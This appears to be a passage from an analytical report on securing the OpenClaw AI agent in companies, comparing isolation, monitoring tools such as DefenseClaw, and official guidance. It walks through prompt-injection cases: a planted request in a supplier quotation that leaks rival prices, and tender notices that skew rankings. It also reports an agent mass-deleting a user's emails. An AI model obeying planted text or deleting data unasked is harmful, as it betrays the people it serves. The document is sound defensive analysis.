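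Critics of bans usually object that they drive use out of sight, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reported that use was still growing despite the warnings, but this doesn't show that employees at Kakao or Naver were ignoring their employers. The growth also didn't last. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reported that by the end of August enthusiasm had cooled substantially since its peak in March.

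The wording of a ban probably affects how many employees hide existing installations, since those who face dismissal have a good reason to keep quiet. Several of the Chinese organisations were instead told to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Balilti also recommends offering an approved alternative, which lets employees do the same work openly.

### What Token Security's 22% counts

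The best-known figure on unapproved use is Token Security's 22%, which summaries describe differently. Business of Tech (2026) reported that about 22% of *employees* at customer companies were using OpenClaw. Balilti's own wording is that 22% of Token's *customers* had employees actively using it.

The two readings of Token's 22% can give very different numbers of users. Suppose Token had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each. If one person used the agent at each of 22 customers, 22% of customers would have a user, but only 22 of the 100,000 employees (0.022%) would be users. If 22% of employees used it, there would be 22,000 users. Token gave neither its number of customers nor the number of users at each, so readers can't calculate the share of employees from its figure.

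The 22% figure is also older than the date now on Balilti's page, 14 October 2026. *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) reported it on 29 January. Token collected the data before the bans described above, so the figure can't show whether bans work or backfire. It does suggest that within about two months of OpenClaw's first release, security staff in many companies had reason to look for it.

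### What each part of isolation stops

Microsoft says companies that still want to evaluate OpenClaw should, at a minimum, run it on a separate machine, give it dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data, monitor its saved instructions, back up its state and rebuild it regularly. Elsewhere in its guidance, it recommends limiting outbound connections and using short-lived tokens.

| Measure | Step of an attack that it stops or limits | What can still happen |
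|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | A malicious program reads the employee's files and saved passwords | The program reads everything on the agent's machine |
| Dedicated accounts with few permissions | The attacker uses the employee's access to other services | The attacker misuses the agent's own accounts |
| Non-sensitive data only | The attacker obtains something valuable | Staff add more valuable data later |
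| Egress control | The agent downloads malware or uploads data to an unknown server | Data leaves through a permitted service |
| Short-lived tokens | The attacker keeps using a stolen token | The attacker uses it before it expires |
| Monitoring | An attack continues unnoticed | A quick theft finishes before anyone responds |
| Regular rebuilds | Malware or a planted rule survives on the machine | Stolen data stays stolen, and changes to outside accounts remain |

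None of these measures stops the first two steps, in which planted text reaches the model and the model follows it. Microsoft assumes that an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process malicious input, so it prioritizes containment and recovery over prevention. This approach helps even if the model is easy to deceive.

The separate machine matters most for technical staff. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* points out that an agent on a developer's laptop could inherit the ability to read server login keys or change source code at machine speed. A container on the same laptop is a weaker substitute because, as Singapore's IMDA warns, containers share parts of the host's operating system and programs can escape from them. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so this concern applies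 less, but IMDA recommends network limits and audit logs for both.

OpenClaw's developers make a different criticism of virtual machines. They argue in their documentation that most agent software keeps the credentials and the shell in one process, so running that process in a virtual machine leaves both inside the same boundary. An attacker who controls the shell can then read the credentials without escaping the virtual machine. OpenClaw is designed to separate its trusted gateway from the place where commands run, but that separation does little in a default installation, where the sandbox is off and commands run on the gateway's own machine.

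IMDA addresses the same problem with credential injection. The agent sends its requests with a placeholder instead of a real token, and a separate service replaces the placeholder with a credential from a secure store. Because the agent never holds the real token, planted text can't make the agent reveal it. Planted text can still make the agent request a harmful action, and the service will attach the real credential to that request unless a rule forbids it.

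The same service can enforce egress control. IMDA prefers a proxy, an intermediary that handles all outgoing requests, to a list of permitted addresses in a firewall. The firewall can only allow or refuse a connection to a file-sharing site, for example, whereas a proxy that inspects requests could allow downloads from the site and refuse uploads. The proxy can also limit how many requests the agent makes, which would slow a theft that sends data out in small pieces.

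Backups can undermine these precautions. Microsoft explains that a copy of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the agent's working state without its credentials, but a copy of the whole OpenClaw directory includes the tokens. Restoring the full copy after an attack may restore the credentials the attacker stole, so the workspace copy is safer.

### What an isolated agent can still leak

An isolated agent can still leak anything the company has given it. Suppose a company runs OpenClaw on its own virtual machine with its own mailbox and lets it contact only the mail service and the model's supplier. A buyer at the company gives it quotations from six packaging firms and asks it to email each firm about anything unclear. One quotation contains a hidden request for the other firms' prices "for comparison". If the model follows the request, the agent includes those prices in an otherwise ordinary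 question to the firm that planted it.

All the technical barriers worked in this case. The attacker never reached the buyer's laptop, stole no token and installed no malware, and the email went through the one service the agent needed for its job. Rebuilding the machine that night wouldn't recover the prices. Only the rule about non-sensitive data would have prevented the loss, by keeping confidential quotations away from the agent, but then the agent could not have done the comparison.

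Isolating an agent also doesn't keep data from an outside model supplier, which still receives the agent's context. A company that objects to this has to run the model itself or keep the data out of the agent's reach.

A strict trial therefore shows whether the software works, but gives little evidence of how useful the agent would be with real mail and customers. Staff who like the agent will want to connect it to more accounts and data. IMDA wants any such extension to be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked defaults. In practice, someone outside the trial team should have to approve each new account or set of data, and assess it together with everything the agent can already reach.

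### OpenShell and DefenseClaw

Management software is meant to make agents safe enough for real work by checking their actions against company rules. Nvidia's OpenShell enforces these rules. Cisco, which builds on it, describes a sandbox that blocks all network access except what a policy file allows, isolates the agent from the core of the operating system, and has a "privacy router" to keep sensitive data local. The controls run outside the agent's process, so a hijacked agent can't switch them off by editing its settings, as it could in some versions of OpenClaw.

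Cisco's DefenseClaw, an open-source program announced for release on 27 March 2026, adds day-to-day administration on top of OpenShell. It works at three points:

- Before installation, it scans skills, plugins and connectors to outside services, along with code that the agent writes, and checks them against lists of what the company allows and blocks.
- While the agent runs, it inspects every message going in and out, because a skill that passed the first scan may change its behaviour later.
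- When an administrator blocks a skill, it revokes the skill's permissions and isolates its files. When an administrator blocks a connector, OpenShell refuses further connections to it. Cisco says either change takes effect within two seconds.

DefenseClaw also sends a record of every prompt, answer, tool call and decision to Splunk, a log-analysis product that Cisco owns. This would help with the poor records that make agent attacks hard to investigate. But the logs also hold a second copy of everything the agent has read, including any customer data or passwords, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the original files.

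Cisco wrote that "Nothing bypasses the admission gate", but its announcement gives no test results. Even if every skill goes through the gate, a harmful one can be admitted if the scanner fails to recognise it, and how often Cisco's Skill Scanner misses one depends heavily on its configuration. The network rules are more dependable than the scans because they don't require the software to recognise an attack. However, they would not have stopped the agent in the quotation example, which used a permitted service.

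### OpenClaw Enterprise

OpenClaw Enterprise is the project's attempt to satisfy IT departments. It started at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and Nvidia have helped develop it. According to Lin, it combines sandboxes with fine-grained permissions, reviews by language models, and hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. It also supports several separate groups of users, which a single ordinary OpenClaw gateway does not do safely. The software is free, and companies run it on their own infrastructure. They can replace the model, sandbox or agent software with other products.

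In September, Lin described it as suitable for "internal pilot workloads" and promised version 1.0 later in the year. Neither that release nor an independent security test appears to have come out by early December. Companies considering it should look for both, since the Foundation's description of the design does not show how well it withstands attack.

In its pilot, OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases and plugins. One of its engineers praised an internal agent, Androidclaw, which reads colleagues' complaints in chat channels, traces the fault, writes a fix and merges it into the company's code. Somebody exploited a similar setup at Cline, where an agent with shell access read bug reports. Unlike Androidclaw's internal channels, those reports were open to strangers. But a colleague could still paste a customer's message into a channel, and Androidclaw also reads logs,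 which can contain text from outside.

OpenAI says its protections for such agents are trusted control services, sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and observability (detailed records of what the agents do). These layers are sensible and resemble what IMDA recommends. Another company can't assume that installing the same software will make it as safe, because OpenAI also has its own security staff and makes the models that the agents use.

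The ordinary version of OpenClaw has moved in the same direction. Franzen reports that version 2.0 added role-based permissions, approval controls, better handling of secrets, auditing, and shared sessions for teams. These features give administrators more control, but shared sessions also let more people supply text to the same agent.

### What official guidance recommends

IMDA's guidance of May 2026 varies the safeguards with the deployment, which makes it more useful than a simple verdict. It distinguishes personal or developer experiments, internal company use, and customer-facing services, and calls for stronger controls in higher-risk company settings. It also advises against using a single agent with access to everything. Using separate agents for scheduling and coding, each with narrow access, limits what an attacker gains by compromising either one.

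IMDA recommends graduated autonomy within a single deployment. An agent may complete low-risk tasks alone, but a person must approve payments, deletions of critical data, code on live systems and messages sent on the organisation's behalf. Ordinary software should enforce those approvals, since an instruction in the agent's prompt can be forgotten or bypassed. The same reasoning applies to the emergency stop, the network rules and the logs, which IMDA wants in a separate system that the agent can't alter. This agrees with earlier advice from the UK National Cyber Security Centre.

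IMDA also tells companies to test the controls, which the vendors' announcements mostly leave out. Before deployment, staff should decide what counts as a pass, then ask the agent to do things it should not be able to do, such as opening a forbidden file. A network rule can look correct in the settings and still fail because of how the underlying system is set up. To test approvals, IMDA suggests asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it pauses, shows what it would delete, and stops if the person refuses.

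Another recommendation is to move OpenClaw's logs out of the temporary folder where it writes them by default. The computer clears that folder at each restart, so a routine restart can destroy evidence of an attack.

IMDA based its guidance on the experience of companies and agencies that had tried OpenClaw, and didn't measure how much each safeguard reduces successful attacks. The guidance also predates OpenClaw 2.0. In May, for example, IMDA noted that standard ways of giving agents fine-grained, role-based permissions were still in development. The advice on separate accounts, outside controls and testing is less outdated because it doesn't depend on the features of one version.

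### An agent that sorts public tenders

Suppose a construction firm wants an agent to read public tender notices every morning and rank the ones worth bidding for. The agent doesn't need access to email. The only private information it needs is the firm's list of criteria, such as preferred regions and minimum contract size, which might be of minor interest to a competitor.

This agent is a good candidate for isolation. The firm can put it on a disposable virtual machine with no shell and no third-party skills. A proxy would let it read the tender sites and contact the model's supplier, and would block all other traffic. The agent would write its ranking to a file, and a separate program would copy it to the bidding team as plain text so that no images or links load when they read it. The firm can rebuild the machine each week and keep no memory between runs, because the criteria rarely change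 and a person can edit them.

Planted text can still distort the ranking. A notice might contain an instruction to put it first or to mark a rival project as unsuitable, and the firm could miss a profitable bid. A keyword search run alongside the agent would list every notice in the firm's trades and regions, and text in one notice could not remove another from the results. Staff can compare the two lists and read a few of the notices that the agent rejected.

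A ban would give up a useful service to prevent a small loss. A full management platform would probably cost more to run than this one agent is worth, although a firm with dozens of such agents might want one. The decision would change if someone asked the agent to download bid documents from any address, which would remove the limit on where it can connect, or to submit bids, which would let it make commitments for the firm.

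### An agent that reads an executive's mail

Suppose the same firm's chief executive wants an agent to read incoming mail, answer routine messages and arrange meetings. This agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta from the first day: the mailbox contains salary disputes, legal advice and discussions of a possible merger; anyone who knows the address can send the agent text; and the agent can send mail outside the company.

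Isolation can't solve this, because the data itself is at risk. The firm could run the agent on a separate machine with a short-lived token, but Microsoft's posture also requires non-sensitive data, and this mailbox would contain sensitive data on any machine. A more resistant model wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker can keep sending emails.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* (Palazzolo) describes how OpenClaw began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on AI safety.

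The firm should refuse to connect OpenClaw to this mailbox and block the OAuth consent that would allow it. The rule needs to cover the chief executive too, since senior people can often get exceptions and their mail is worth the most to a thief.

The firm can still offer part of the service. A scheduling agent could see when the executive is free or busy, but not meeting titles or attendees, and propose times for a human assistant to confirm. A second agent could sort routine outside mail sent to a separate public address and draft replies, without access to the main mailbox or permission to send. A managed assistant could summarise internal messages if the firm can exclude the most sensitive files and mail from outsiders, but the firm should test the exclusion first because Microsoft 365 Copilot has leaked data repeatedly.

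The firm should give the agent access to the full mailbox only after an independent test, run with the model and settings it plans to use, in which attackers write emails specifically to defeat the product's controls. A new version of the product is not enough by itself. The firm would also need software that prevents the agent from sending anything outside the company or permanently deleting mail without approval from someone who can see the recipient and the full text.
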